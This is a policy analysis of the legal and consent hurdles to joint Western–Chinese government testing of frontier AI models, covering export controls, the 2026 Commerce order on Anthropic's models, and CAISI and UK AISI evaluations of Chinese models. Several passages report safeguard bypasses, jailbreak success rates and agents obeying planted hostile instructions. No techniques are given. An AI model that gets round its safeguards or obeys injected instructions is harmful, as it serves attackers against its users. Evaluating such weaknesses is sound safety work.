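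Mistakes of this kind can matter even when nobody is hurt. War on the Rocks (2026), an American journal on defence policy, reports that in the spring of 2026, during the American operation against Iran, an AI system produced a false piece of intelligence that almost "started a war" between Washington and Beijing. It places the new US–Chinese incident channel in the tradition of the Washington–Moscow hotline of 1963, which the superpowers used to prevent miscalculation during the Middle East wars of 1967 and 1973. In 2013 the United States and Russia extended a related system of communication centres to cyber crises. There is no public record of the US–Chinese channel operating, so testers could not yet rely on it.

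The two sides can lower the risk by telling each other before a test which models will run, when, and from which network addresses, and by each naming an officer who can stop it. Both should keep a copy of the logs. Declaring the addresses would also make it harder to pass off a real intrusion as a runaway test, since neither side could blame a test for activity from an undeclared address. If they cannot agree on these details, they should keep the machines off the internet and leave out any test that needs a live connection.

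## Checking export-control law

The partners in a test can agree between themselves on escorts, isolated machines and declared network addresses, but export-control law determines whether a Chinese tester may lawfully receive anything. It may require a government licence before she receives a file or a technical briefing, and an American company that skips the licence risks criminal as well as civil penalties. American law matters most because American companies own most of the closed models that foreign governments want to test, and because its controls still apply to American technology after it goes abroad.

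The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) runs the main American export-control system under the Export Administration Regulations. To check a request against these rules, an official needs to know what the testers would receive, whether sharing it counts as an export, and who the testers work for. Commerce can also issue a special order to a single company, as it did in June 2026.

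### Weights, test software and answers

The regulations cover goods, software and technology, meaning information needed to develop, produce or use something. The most sensitive items are on a control list, which shows the destinations that require a licence for each item. An unlisted American item can usually be exported without a licence, but BIS can still require one because of who will receive the item or how they will use it.

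Model weights were on the US export-control list for less than two years. In January 2025, in its last days, the Biden administration created entry 4E091 for the weights of closed models trained with 10²⁶ or more computing operations. According to Mondaq's *BIS Issues Long-Awaited Export Controls On AI*, later fine-tuning counted towards the total, so a model trained with 9 × 10²⁵ operations and fine-tuned with another 2 × 10²⁵ would have crossed the threshold. The entry excluded published weights and any closed model less powerful than the strongest published one. All other weights above the threshold needed a licence for every destination, and BIS would have presumed refusal for most, including China. The rule also covered foreign weights trained on chips under US export controls, so a Chinese institute sending a Chinese model to London might have needed US permission.

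The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would repeal the AI Diffusion Rule, and BIS told its officers not to enforce it in the meantime, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. The rule was not formally repealed until an interim rule took effect on 19 November 2026. Holland & Knight's *Controls In The Cloud* (2026) lists the removal of 4E091 among the interim rule's changes.

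An American company's closed weights are still technology subject to the regulations, but Commerce now needs some other ground to stop their transfer, such as a blacklisted recipient, a prohibited use like weapons or military intelligence, or an order to the company. The written rule on weights, a laboratory's most sensitive possession, is therefore looser than it was in early 2025, which strengthens the case for keeping them out of any test.

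Ordinary benchmark code is not on the export-control list, but some test material is. Since 2022 BIS has controlled software specially designed to generate, deliver or direct intrusion tools, with an exemption for people who disclose vulnerabilities so they can be fixed. A tester could report a flaw under that exemption, but would probably need a licence to give a Chinese ministry the automated attack program that found it. The list has separate entries for technology used to produce certain pathogens. Secret nuclear-weapons data falls under a different statute, which BIS does not administer.

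### When sharing becomes an export

Sending a file to Shanghai is an export. So is showing controlled technology to a Chinese citizen in San Francisco, because the deemed-export rule treats the release as an export to the person's most recent country of citizenship or permanent residency. Showing controlled technology to a visitor from CAICT, the ministry think tank that evaluates Chinese models, could therefore be an export to China even if it happened in the laboratory's meeting room. If the visitor had since become a citizen of Singapore, it would be an export to Singapore. Permanent residents of the United States do not count as foreign persons, so the rule does not apply to them.

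The regulations don't cover published information, so anyone may share it with anyone, including a blacklisted institute. This applies to the Network's printed guidance and, depending on their licence terms, most open-weight models.

Closed models are harder to classify because users of a hosted model never receive the model itself. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* argues that sending a prompt and getting an answer is probably not a "release" of technology. The user sees no weights, architecture or source code, and BIS has said that theoretical or potential access to technology is not a release. BIS has also classed cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. According to the essay, Commerce will likely reply that a determined user can copy a model through distillation. But a skilled programmer can also reconstruct source code from a finished program, and the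 deemed-export rule still does not cover finished programs.

The essay's reading of "release" is persuasive. Its suggestion that a company might plausibly rely on the exemption for published software is less convincing, because Anthropic never distributed the software behind its hosted models, and the exemption does not help before a model is released. A theory from Alan Rozenshtein, an American law professor, could matter more for testing. He has suggested that a model's individual answers might be controlled technology if they contain information necessary for developing a controlled item. Few answers from a test in ordinary subjects would qualify, but a full answer about producing a listed pathogen, from a model with its safeguards off, might.

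### The Entity List and the Chinese institutes

The Entity List names foreign organisations that American suppliers need a licence to serve. A committee from the Departments of Commerce, State, Defense and Energy, joined by the Treasury where appropriate, decides who is on it. According to the Federal Register (2025), the committee adds an organisation by majority vote but needs a unanimous vote to remove one.

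The committee added BAAI, the Beijing academy among CnAISDA's members, in March 2025. *US slaps trade restrictions on dozens of entities with eye on China* reports that the stated reason for that month's Chinese AI listings was work on advanced AI, supercomputers and chips for users with close ties to the Chinese military industry. BAAI said it was "shocked" and called itself a private non-profit research institution, according to ABC News' *US adds Chinese tech firms to its export control list*. Such listings normally cover everything subject to the regulations, so even unlisted test code would need a licence, and BIS normally presumes refusal.

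BAAI is the only one of CnAISDA's eight members whose listing is well documented, but this does not establish that the other seven are unlisted or harmless. BIS added nobody to the list between October 2025 and July 2026, the longest gap since 2008 according to a think tank cited by S&P Global (2026), so a body's absence may reflect inactivity at BIS more than a judgement that the body is harmless. On the day of the decision, an official should search the US government's screening list for each institute's Chinese name and English aliases. CCID needs a closer look in any case, because its testing services for the military industry could bring it under the separate rules on military users.

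Ownership and shared staff complicate the search. In September 2025 BIS extended the restrictions to any organisation at least 50 per cent owned by listed ones, but in November it suspended the extension for a year as part of a trade deal with China. *BIS Suspends "Affiliates Rule" For One Year* (Swanson, 2025) gives 10 November 2026 as the end of the suspension, so anyone dealing with a subsidiary must now confirm whether the extension is back in force. A university professor who also holds a post at BAAI poses a similar problem, because she will still know what she learned as the university's tester when she works at BAAI.

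The Entity List restricts what Americans supply to listed companies but does not stop them from examining those companies' products. Commerce listed the Chinese developer Zhipu, now Z.AI, in January 2025, and CAISI can still download and test its open models. Sending Z.AI unpublished test code, however, could fall under the restriction.

### The June 2026 order

Commerce went beyond these general rules on 12 June 2026, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic needed a licence before giving Fable 5 or Mythos 5 to foreign nationals anywhere. Three days earlier, Anthropic had released Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5, the same underlying model with fewer safeguards, to a small group of cyber-defence partners. According to a Bloomberg report on the letter, reprinted in News Times (2026), Lutnick threatened civil and criminal penalties. Anthropic said in its *Statement on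 the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that the order covered its own foreign employees. It switched both models off for everyone because it could not check users' nationality in real time.

Lutnick had used an "is informed" letter, in which BIS privately tells one company that it needs a licence for something the general rules allow without one. BIS sends such letters fairly regularly to chip suppliers about particular Chinese customers. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"*, no earlier letter had been as broad.

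The letter's legal basis was weak. The Harvard essay explains that Lutnick cited a regulation on military-intelligence users in certain countries, including China and Russia, but restricted every foreign national and did not identify the military use he feared. He also cited a statutory power to set interim controls on emerging technology. Four members of Congress asked in a letter whether Commerce had followed the interagency and public-notice process that this statute requires (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). Jeffrey Kessler, who heads BIS, told a House committee in July that such letters do not necessarily go through the review by State, Defense and Energy that licence applications receive. A company had by then sued over the order, but Commerce withdrew it within weeks, and no court is known to have ruled on whether hosted access is an export.

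The immediate cause was a report by Amazon researchers who had bypassed Fable's safeguards and used it to find software flaws. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says that several weaker models, including the Chinese Kimi K2.7, could find the same flaws. Anthropic still trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and promised the government earlier access to future models. On 26 June Commerce let a group of American organisations use Mythos again. On 30 June Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement for both models, "including deemed export" (quoted in Cybersecurity News, 2026). *Ceasefire, Not Peace Treaty* (2026), by the law firm Spencer Fane, says he reserved the right to reinstate it if circumstances changed or Anthropic broke its commitments.

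The UK AISI had helped to test Fable's safeguards before the launch, but on the terms that Anthropic and Bloomberg describe, British testers needed a licence just as Chinese testers did. Commerce could stop a joint test partway through with a similar letter, so any testing agreement should settle in advance what would then happen to logs and unfinished findings. S&P Global reports that Kessler also warned the House committee that BIS could restrict the models of any developer that ignored the June executive order's voluntary scheme for sharing models with the government before release. A developer considering whether to admit Chinese testers will take that warning into account, whatever its lawyers think of the June letter.

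### Renting chips to Chinese users

The interim rule of November 2026 concerns the computers a test runs on. It requires a licence to send advanced chips to a data centre abroad that gives Chinese-headquartered companies more than 12 million units of "total processing performance", BIS's measure of chip power. Nvidia's H100, a common AI chip, is rated at about 15,800 units, so the threshold equals roughly 760 H100s. A Chinese team running an open-weight model on 64 rented H100s would use about 8% of the threshold.

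A small test could still cause trouble, because BIS adds up all the computing power that such companies receive at one data centre or at several linked ones. Holland & Knight also quote a passage in which BIS extends the rule to a data centre whose non-Chinese customer is "providing SI models to" a Chinese company. An American developer that ran its model in, say, Ireland for Chinese testers could in principle bring the Irish data centre under the rule if the computing power exceeded the threshold. Hosting the test in the United States would probably avoid this, since the rule applies to chips sent abroad or moved between users there.

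BIS had advised that selling computing capacity was a service outside its regulations. WilmerHale's *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) points out that the bureau had lobbied for a bill to give it power over remote access, that the bill has not passed, and that the legal authority for parts of the rule is therefore unclear. The rule does not settle whether a model's answers are exports, because it is based on the physical chips. But it shows that BIS is willing to regulate remote use without waiting for Congress. Licences are available case by case, according to Dechert's *New AI Export Controls* (2026).

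### The five levels under American law

The table applies these rules to the five levels of access, first for a Chinese institute that is not on the Entity List and then for BAAI.

| Level | Unlisted institute, such as CAICT if its search comes back clean | BAAI |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Exchange of methods | No licence for published or ordinary methods; licence for attack tools and controlled weapons technology | Licence for almost any unpublished technical material |
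| 2. Open-weight models | No licence for the weights; code and logs as at level 1 | No licence for the weights; licence for unpublished code and technical logs |
| 3. Released closed models | Probably no licence | Unsettled, since it depends on whether an answer is technology or part of a service |
| 4. Pre-release, safeguards on | Probably no licence, but a high chance of a special order | As at level 3, with a higher chance of a special order |
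| 5. Pre-release, safeguards off | Licence if answers contain controlled technology; otherwise unsettled | The same, and BIS would probably refuse |

The law barely distinguishes level 3 from level 4, because a model's release date has almost no bearing on whether a hosted answer is an export, even though it matters a great deal to a rival. The lack of a clear licence requirement at levels 4 and 5 therefore reflects a gap in the regulations, not approval by Commerce.

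BIS issues the licences after review by the other departments, and a company can ask it for an advisory opinion first. The regulations exempt some exports by US government agencies, which might help CAISI, but these exemptions generally do not apply to organisations on the Entity List. For level 1, a narrower allowance may be enough. Since 2022 BIS has let Americans share some less sensitive technology with listed bodies while developing a standard intended for publication. An exchange of practices between governments would not automatically qualify, so running it as work on a published testing standard would help.

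### Britain and the European Union

Britain has no general deemed-export rule. Its controls apply when software or technology leaves the country, including by email or through remote access from abroad. Showing the same material to a Chinese visitor in London needs a licence only in narrow cases, chiefly where the person sharing it knows it is meant for weapons of mass destruction. A visitor who flies home with a controlled file on her laptop is exporting it. Since 2022 the government has also been able to require licences for otherwise uncontrolled items with a military use in China.

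The EU's 2021 dual-use regulation similarly treats making technology available electronically to someone outside the Union as an export. National authorities issue the licences, so the European AI Office, which represents the EU in the Network's exercises, could agree to a test that a French or German authority later blocked. Neither system had an equivalent of 4E091 when the United States introduced it.

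American export-control rules still apply when a test is held in London. If CAISI or an American company gives controlled technology to the UK AISI, and a British official then shows it to a Chinese colleague, American law treats this as a deemed re-export to China. British hosts should find out which of their tools and datasets came from the United States before they let a team that includes Chinese evaluators use them.

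### What China could keep at home

China's commerce and science ministries maintain a catalogue of technologies whose export they prohibit or restrict. In August 2020, while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok, they added personalised recommendation technology and AI interactive interfaces, including speech recognition. A company that wants to export a restricted technology needs preliminary approval before serious negotiations begin, and a licence before the transfer. The entry on interactive interfaces could plausibly cover parts of a closed chatbot. China's Export Control Law of 2020 adds a rule similar to deemed-export rules, which also covers Chinese citizens and organisations that provide controlled items to foreigners.

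Chinese companies publish new open-weight models every few weeks, so Beijing has evidently not used these powers against such releases. Foreign testers can therefore study much of China's frontier without applying for permission. A request to examine an unreleased or closed Chinese model could lead the ministries to revisit the catalogue.

China's data rules cover test results. The CAC, the internet regulator, must assess any export of "important data", roughly data that could endanger national security or the economy if it leaked, and it counts remote viewing from abroad as an export. Rules from 2024 ease this somewhat, because organisations need not treat data as important until an authority has notified them or published a designation. Scores on a shared Mandarin benchmark should be exportable, but the CAC might well block a log showing that a model can break into Chinese industrial control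 systems. The ministry employing the testers could also classify such a log under the State Secrets Law, and it could then leave China only with official approval. Chinese testers could therefore lawfully take part in a test but be unable to share the findings their partners most wanted. The partners should agree on the permitted outputs, and get Chinese clearance for them, before the first run.

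### Whether an agreement between governments could override the rules

A joint statement by Trump and Xi would not itself change any of these rules, but it could lead the executive on each side to change them, because most of the obstacles are regulations or licensing decisions rather than statutes. Commerce could license a named test, write an exemption for official evaluations, or promise not to send another letter like the one it sent in June. The Chinese ministries that keep the catalogue could approve an export under it. British ministers and European national authorities also have discretion to issue licences.

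Some limits would remain. An American president cannot set aside an act of Congress by executive agreement, and Congress has reserved a say over sharing nuclear-weapons data. Since 2011, its spending bills have also restricted bilateral work with China by the White House science office, but not by the Commerce Department. The two countries' science and technology agreement, renewed in December 2024 for five years, covers basic research but excludes critical and emerging technologies, so it does not cover testing frontier models.

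BAAI would be the hardest case. Taking it off the Entity List requires every department on the committee to agree, so an objection from Defense alone would keep it there unless the president intervened. A licence for one exercise, limited to named people and files, would be quicker. Choosing a testing partner that is not on the list would be quicker still, and BAAI could provide little that other partners could not for a comparison of methods or of open-weight results.

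## Securing the developers' consent

Licences from Washington and clearance from Beijing would make a joint test lawful, but a developer would still have to supply a model. Outsiders can use an unreleased closed model only if the company gives them access, and neither American nor British law requires it to. UK AISI has no statutory power to demand a model. The executive order that Trump signed on 2 June 2026 is meant to give his government an early look at powerful models, but Tech Policy Press' *Trump signs previously shelved AI executive order* quotes a clause in it that rules out mandatory licensing or preclearance. British and American officials can therefore ask a company to give a Chinese institute access at level 4 or 5, but they cannot promise it.

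### The agreements with UK AISI and CAISI

CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, some of them on unreleased models. *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, published by CAISI's parent agency, NIST, says that developers frequently supply versions with reduced or removed safeguards. Evaluators from other parts of the government may take part, and the agreements allow testing in classified environments. Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI signed agreements in May 2026. OpenAI and Anthropic first signed in 2024 and have since renegotiated their agreements. Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, and xAI agree to let US government test AI models* counts these five as all the major American laboratories.

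NIST gives the purposes of the agreements with developers, which include informing the government about "the state of international AI competition", but no terms on confidentiality, intellectual property or foreign governments. The texts do not appear to be public. Federal law gives developers some protection, because a federal employee who discloses a company's trade secrets without authority can be fired and imprisoned for up to a year, but that statute would not apply to a visiting Chinese tester.

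The June order added a second voluntary arrangement. Tech Times' *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models* (2026) reports that the arrangement must protect developers' intellectual property and confidential information and guard against insiders. In August, according to CBS News' *Trump administration finalizes AI framework, official says*, a White House official confirmed that the administration had finished the framework but gave no details.

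The British documents are looser still. The UK government's *Memorandum of Understanding between UK and OpenAI on AI opportunities* says it is voluntary and not legally binding, and that cooperation "may include" a new programme for sharing technical information. It leaves room for separate binding agreements, which probably contain any confidentiality terms. The December 2025 memorandum with Google DeepMind is a statement of "shared intent".

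The most important contract term here is whether UK AISI or CAISI may pass results to a third government, and the public record doesn't settle it. The American institute said in 2024 that it would work closely with its British partner when it gave OpenAI and Anthropic feedback on their models, so both companies knew from the start that one foreign government would be involved. Since then, under a memorandum summarised in the Australian Government's *Overview of the memorandum of understanding on artificial intelligence safety and security* (2026), Britain and Australia aim to share information about emerging AI capabilities and risks, which could mean general lessons or a particular company's unpublished scores. Before offering results to anyone, an official should read the contract with the developer and, if it names no further recipients, assume that the developer has to agree to each one.

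### What the companies have said about China

Anthropic's position is the most explicit. Its terms already barred customers in China, and in September 2025 it extended the ban to organisations anywhere that Chinese entities control, including through majority ownership. Anthropic's *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025) argues that such firms face legal requirements to share data and cooperate with intelligence services, which they would find hard to resist whatever their staff wanted. A state institute such as CAICT is more exposed to those requirements than a private subsidiary in Singapore. Anthropic would have to make an exception to its rule even to give CAICT an ordinary account (level 3 access).

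The rule probably also costs Anthropic money. TRT World's *US tech giant Anthropic bans China-controlled firms amid AI security concerns* (2025) put the revenue at stake in the hundreds of millions. Chhabra (2025), testifying to the US Senate for Anthropic, said no other frontier company had gone so far. Free Malaysia Today's *US AI giant Anthropic bars Chinese-owned entities* (2025) notes that OpenAI's products are unavailable in China, but according to Chhabra, OpenAI had no matching ownership rule at the time.

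Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has since argued for slowing AI development and talking to Beijing about it. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) proposed three steps. Companies would first give outside evaluators ongoing access like an employee's. Companies in democratic countries would then agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress. Finally, democratic governments would try to coordinate with authoritarian ones "to the extent this is possible". He wanted the United States to keep its lead throughout. *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*, in The Indian Express, reports that he backed chip restrictions on China and stronger measures against model theft and distillation. In November, in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) restated the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export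 controls", and said Anthropic had begun working with embedded evaluators.

The first and third steps involve different parties, so quoting them together does not make a case for Chinese participation. The evaluators in the first step are independent bodies such as the American non-profit METR, and China comes in only at the third, as a government to negotiate with. An earlier Anthropic report gives supporters of Chinese participation a better argument. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic is sounding the alarm on the next generation of AI* quotes the report's conclusion that a real slowdown would need laboratories in several countries to stop, and each to be able to verify that the others had. If Anthropic means this, someone Beijing trusts will eventually have to check something at Anthropic. But that check would establish whether a training run had stopped, which an inspector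 might do from records of computer use without questioning the model, so Anthropic could accept it and still refuse level 4.

Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that the industry should pace frontier development and said OpenAI would adopt embedded evaluators too, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. His commitment concerns independent evaluators, so an official can infer little from it about how OpenAI would answer a request from CAICT.

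### Would developers withdraw?

Opponents also argue that Chinese participation would weaken the tests governments already run. Developers would share less with every government, they say, and Britain and America would lose early warning that they have now. Developers could do this because they give access voluntarily. Anthropic's refusal to give UK AISI early access to Claude Mythos 5.1 shows how easily a company can say no, though nothing suggests that China was a factor.

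No American developer is publicly known to have had a Chinese government evaluator take part in a pre-release test, so the evidence is indirect. Some of it counts against the argument, because developers evidently don't object to wider access as such. As the American programme took in evaluators from more agencies and moved into classified settings, OpenAI and Anthropic stayed and three more companies joined. OpenAI let UK AISI test GPT-5.6 Sol with its cyber filters off in July 2026, two months after Britain agreed to share information with Australia. Anthropic widened access to Mythos, its most sensitive model at the time, from roughly 50 organisations to 200, according to Mondaq's *White House Issues Executive Order On AI And Cybersecurity*.

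Developers object to losing control over who takes part in testing and for how long. A draft of the June executive order gave the government up to 90 days with a model before other trusted partners received it. Some in the industry pressed for 14 days, according to BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026), and the signed version allows 30. The order also lets the government help developers choose those trusted partners, without setting criteria for the choice. Juan Londoño of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, warned that officials could use such powers against companies in conflict with the administration, as Tom's Hardware's *Trump signs AI executive order seeking 30-day government access to frontier models* reports. Companies and their allies bargained hard over their own government's access, so they are unlikely to be less demanding about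 Beijing's.

The argument therefore treats two predictions as one. The first, that a developer would refuse a particular pre-release test with Chinese participants, is very likely to be right, and for Anthropic close to certain. The second, that the developer would also cut back what it gives UK AISI and CAISI, depends on how the host government behaves. A company that can veto the Chinese test has no need to withdraw from other tests. It would have a reason to withdraw if the host passed on the company's results without asking, or pressed it to accept visitors it had turned down.

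The US government could realistically pressure developers to consent. Anthropic promised Washington earlier access to its future models in the same month that the Commerce Department restricted Fable and Mythos, so some agreements described as voluntary are already fairly reluctant. A president who wanted a joint test as a diplomatic gift to Beijing could probably get one company to consent. But a good test needs more than consent, since the developer has to build the special version, explain the model's quirks and fix faults in the setup. An unwilling company can do all this slowly. It might also keep sending models to UK AISI but quietly leave out the reasoning text or the version without refusals, and an official could take months to notice.

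By a rough calculation, even a small risk that the developer withdraws could outweigh the benefit of admitting Chinese specialists. If an existing British test is worth 100 and the specialists would add 5 by finding things the British team would miss, the expected value of admitting them is 105 × (1 − *p*), where *p* is the probability that the developer withdraws altogether. This falls below 100 once *p* passes about 4.8%. The figure of 5 is a guess, and a level 5 test of Chinese-language safeguards might justify a higher one, but even at 20 the break-even probability is only about 17%. The calculation is different at levels 1 and 2, where developers of closed models don't have to supply anything and so have little to withdraw.

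The one remaining worry at those lower levels is leaks. An evaluator who spent June testing OpenAI's unreleased model might spend September comparing methods with a team from Beijing, and OpenAI may fear what she lets slip. The institute can assign different people to the two jobs, though a small institute will find this awkward. Before accepting any request, an official should also ask each developer privately what it would do. Developers may bluff, but their answers would be better evidence than anything now public.

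### Evaluations that do not depend on consent

The European Commission can compel a developer to let it evaluate a model. Since 2 August 2026, Article 92 of the EU's AI Act has allowed the Commission's AI Office to evaluate a general-purpose model either when the developer's documents do not establish compliance with the Act or when the Office is investigating a systemic risk, meaning one large enough to affect the whole Union. The Office can demand access through an API or by deeper technical means, including source code, and it can appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

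This power mostly concerns models already on the European market. The Act excludes testing and development before a model goes on sale there, but under the Commission's guidance developers' duties begin at the start of the main training run, so the Office might try to act earlier. A developer can also avoid the power by not selling in Europe. Meta withheld its multimodal Llama models from the EU in 2024, citing regulatory uncertainty. That dispute was about regulation in general, but it is the nearest case of a developer responding to compulsion by withholding a model.

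Article 78 of the Act requires the Commission, and anyone else involved in applying it, to protect trade secrets and source code. The Commission may exchange confidential information with regulators outside the EU, but only where necessary and only with those that have signed an arrangement guaranteeing adequate confidentiality. Sharing confidential findings with China would be lawful in principle. The recipient would have to be a regulator, which fits the CAC but rules out Shanghai AI Laboratory and BAAI. The Commission would also have to judge Chinese confidentiality adequate despite the National Intelligence Law, and I see no persuasive way for its lawyers to do so. No confidentiality arrangement between the Commission and a Chinese AI regulator is publicly known. If a Chinese institute joined a Network exercise, the AI Office's staff could share only published findings there.

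The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which Trump and executives of six companies signed on 29 September 2026, also brings outsiders into the laboratories. Each company agreed to monitor its models, set up an internal team to check the controls, hire an independent external auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee receive the reports. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord creates no government-appointed auditor and no common testing method. It is also voluntary, and *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) reports that it adds no regulatory requirements.

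The accord needs a developer's consent twice, first to sign and then to choose the auditor. The auditor reports to the company's board, and no foreign government gains anything from it. The signatories are not the same group as the companies that test with CAISI. Meta and Nvidia signed the accord but are not among the five companies with the May CAISI agreements, and Microsoft has a CAISI agreement but did not sign the accord. For an official, the accord is useful as a possible substitute for direct access. If a developer's auditor published a finding, a Chinese institute could read it without the developer having to admit anyone new.

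### What a developer would need in writing

A developer willing to consider Chinese testers would want its main contract to be with the host government, because it can enforce a promise from UK AISI or CAISI far more easily than one from a state institute in Beijing. The host would then make a separate agreement with the Chinese side and answer to the developer for any breach of it. The table lists the most important terms.

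| Written term | How a breach might show | What the developer could do |
|---|---|---|
| Only named testers connect, and each declares other posts | Login records and staff lists | Cancel that person's access |
| Transcripts stay on the developer's machines | Records of downloads and copying | End the test at once |
| Results go only to listed recipients | Each copy has slightly different wording, so a leaked passage identifies its source | Exclude that recipient from later tests |
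| Nobody trains a model on the outputs | Invented facts planted in unscored answers reappear in a rival's model | Publish the evidence and end the programme |
| The host does not pressure the developer to renew | The developer knows at once | Reduce what it shares with the host |

Most of these checks detect copied text, and none covers what a tester remembers. Planted facts won't reveal copying if the rival filters its training data or never uses that part of the log. Detection could also take a long time, since a rival model trained on stolen transcripts might not appear until a year after the test.

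Punishment is a weaker safeguard against leaks than detection. The strongest sanction is exclusion from future tests, which deters an institute that wants to come back but does little to deter an intelligence service that already has what it wanted. A developer could ask the host government for an indemnity, a promise to pay for losses from a leak. But the loss from a leaked safeguard failure is hard to estimate, and a finance ministry would probably refuse an open-ended promise. If the host were reluctant to sign, I expect the developer would learn a good deal about how much the host trusts the arrangement.

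## Establishing what China would offer in return

A developer deciding whether to open its models to Chinese testers will ask what it or its government gets in return. The usual answer is reciprocity, meaning that China must open its own developers' models to foreign government testers on matching terms. But most of China's strongest models are open-weight, and American and British testers have been evaluating them since 2025 without needing consent. An official therefore has to work out what Western governments still cannot learn about Chinese models, and whether Beijing would let them learn it.

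### What foreign tests have already found

In September 2025 CAISI published its first evaluation of DeepSeek, comparing three of the company's models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks. The best American model solved over 20% more of the software and hacking tasks than the best DeepSeek model. With a common jailbreak, DeepSeek's most secure model answered 94% of openly malicious requests, against 8% for the American models. Agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as agents built on the American models to follow hostile instructions planted in their work. That November CAISI tested Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking, which agreed with about 26% of Communist Party talking points when questioned in Chinese and 7% in English.

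The best-known result concerns DeepSeek V4 Pro, which CAISI (2026) ran on rented servers in April 2026. CAISI used nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. It combined the scores with a method from school testing, treating models as students and tasks as exam questions. Each model has an ability θ, each task has a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability σ(θ − δ), where σ is the logistic function, which converts any number into a probability. A model whose ability equals a task's difficulty has a 50% chance of solving it.

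CAISI rescales the abilities so that each additional 400 points multiplies the odds of solving a task by ten. V4 Pro scored 800, Anthropic's Opus 4.6 scored 999 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. GPT-5.5's 460-point lead over V4 Pro makes its odds about 14 times as good, so it should solve about 93% of the tasks that V4 Pro has an even chance of solving. V4 Pro's score was closest to that of GPT-5, which OpenAI had released about eight months earlier.

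British testers looked only at hacking. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes two kinds of test on V4 Pro and Z.ai's GLM-5.2. The first was a set of 70 short tasks, each attempted five times, ranging from problems a data analyst might manage to ones for specialists with ten years' experience. The second was a simulated company network of about 20 machines, where a full attack has 32 steps and would take a human expert about 20 hours. AISI concluded that the two models trailed the frontier by 4 to 7 months, compared with a gap of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025.

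CAISI published its own results on GLM-5.2, *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), on 8 July, 22 days after the model's release. The table compares the two institutes' findings.

| Chinese model | Tester | What the test covered | Closest American model | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (April 2026) | CAISI | Five domains | GPT-5 | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.5 | About 5 months |
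| GLM-5.2 (June 2026) | CAISI | All domains tested | GPT-5.2 | About 6 months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI | Hacking | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Short hacking tasks | Opus 4.6 | About 4 months |
| GLM-5.2 | UK AISI | Simulated network | Opus 4.5 | Just under 7 months |

The joint test of Kimi K3 in July shows what testers lose when they don't have the weights. UK AISI and CAISI ran only selected tests because of the way the model was hosted. Their overall estimate of its hacking ability rests on a single benchmark of 41 tasks, in which a model has to turn a known software flaw into a working attack, so the margin of error is wider than for other models. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against an average of 76.2% for the leading American models, a figure from The Decoder's *Kimi K3 trails frontier US models by a wide margin*. It never gained full control of a target, while the American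 models did so in an average of 20 of the 41 tasks. In a simulated network, it reached step 17 on average and completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts.

### How far to trust the eight months

DeepSeek's own results show V4 Pro matching American models only about two months older. An AI developer known as Ex0bit rejected CAISI's figure, telling Inside Telecom in *US, China Compete for Global Control of AI Infrastructure Stack* that there was "no 'gap'". He gave no argument there, but one can be made from CAISI's own table. V4 Pro beat Opus 4.6 on four of the nine benchmarks and came within five points of it on two more. The lag comes from the other three, which are hacking challenges (32% against 46%), the PortBench software test (44% against 60%), and the ARC-AGI-2 abstract reasoning test (46% against 63%).

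CAISI estimated the hacking score from a subset of the tasks, and neither PortBench nor the version of ARC-AGI-2 it used is public. CAISI also weights each domain equally, and hacking and abstract reasoning had one benchmark each. If the weighting applies to these nine benchmarks alone, the three on which V4 Pro did badly make up about half of the total weight.

CAISI has a good defence, though. It chose its benchmarks before it saw any results, and developers are least likely to have trained on the questions in a private test. Nearly every strong model now scores above 90% on public mathematics problems, so those scores barely distinguish them. The eight-month figure is probably a fair measure of how V4 Pro handles unfamiliar problems, but outsiders can't check it. A Chinese institute could if CAISI handed over PortBench, but CAISI would then have to treat the test as no longer secret.

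AISI says its results probably understate the Chinese models' abilities slightly, because it made no special effort to elicit their best performance. CAISI found that GLM-5.2's mathematics scores fell by 5–10% without an answer format that Z.ai had published. American developers had switched off the outer filters on the models used for comparison so that the institutes could see those models' full ability. Help from Chinese developers might raise their models' scores a little, which gives the developers a mild interest in cooperating.

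Beijing's most likely complaint is that CAISI is partisan. When the September 2025 evaluation came out, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick announced that "American AI dominates", and CAISI's instructions are to assess the systems of "adversary" countries. But CAISI doesn't appear to hide awkward results. In 2025 it reported that DeepSeek's models cost more to use than comparable American ones, and in 2026 it reported that DeepSeek's V4 Pro was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks. It also reported that none of the 31 public hijacking attacks it tried on GLM-5.2 worked. UK AISI's estimate of GLM-5.2's hacking ability agrees with CAISI's, although the two estimates are not fully independent because the institutes work together and CAISI uses British testing software.

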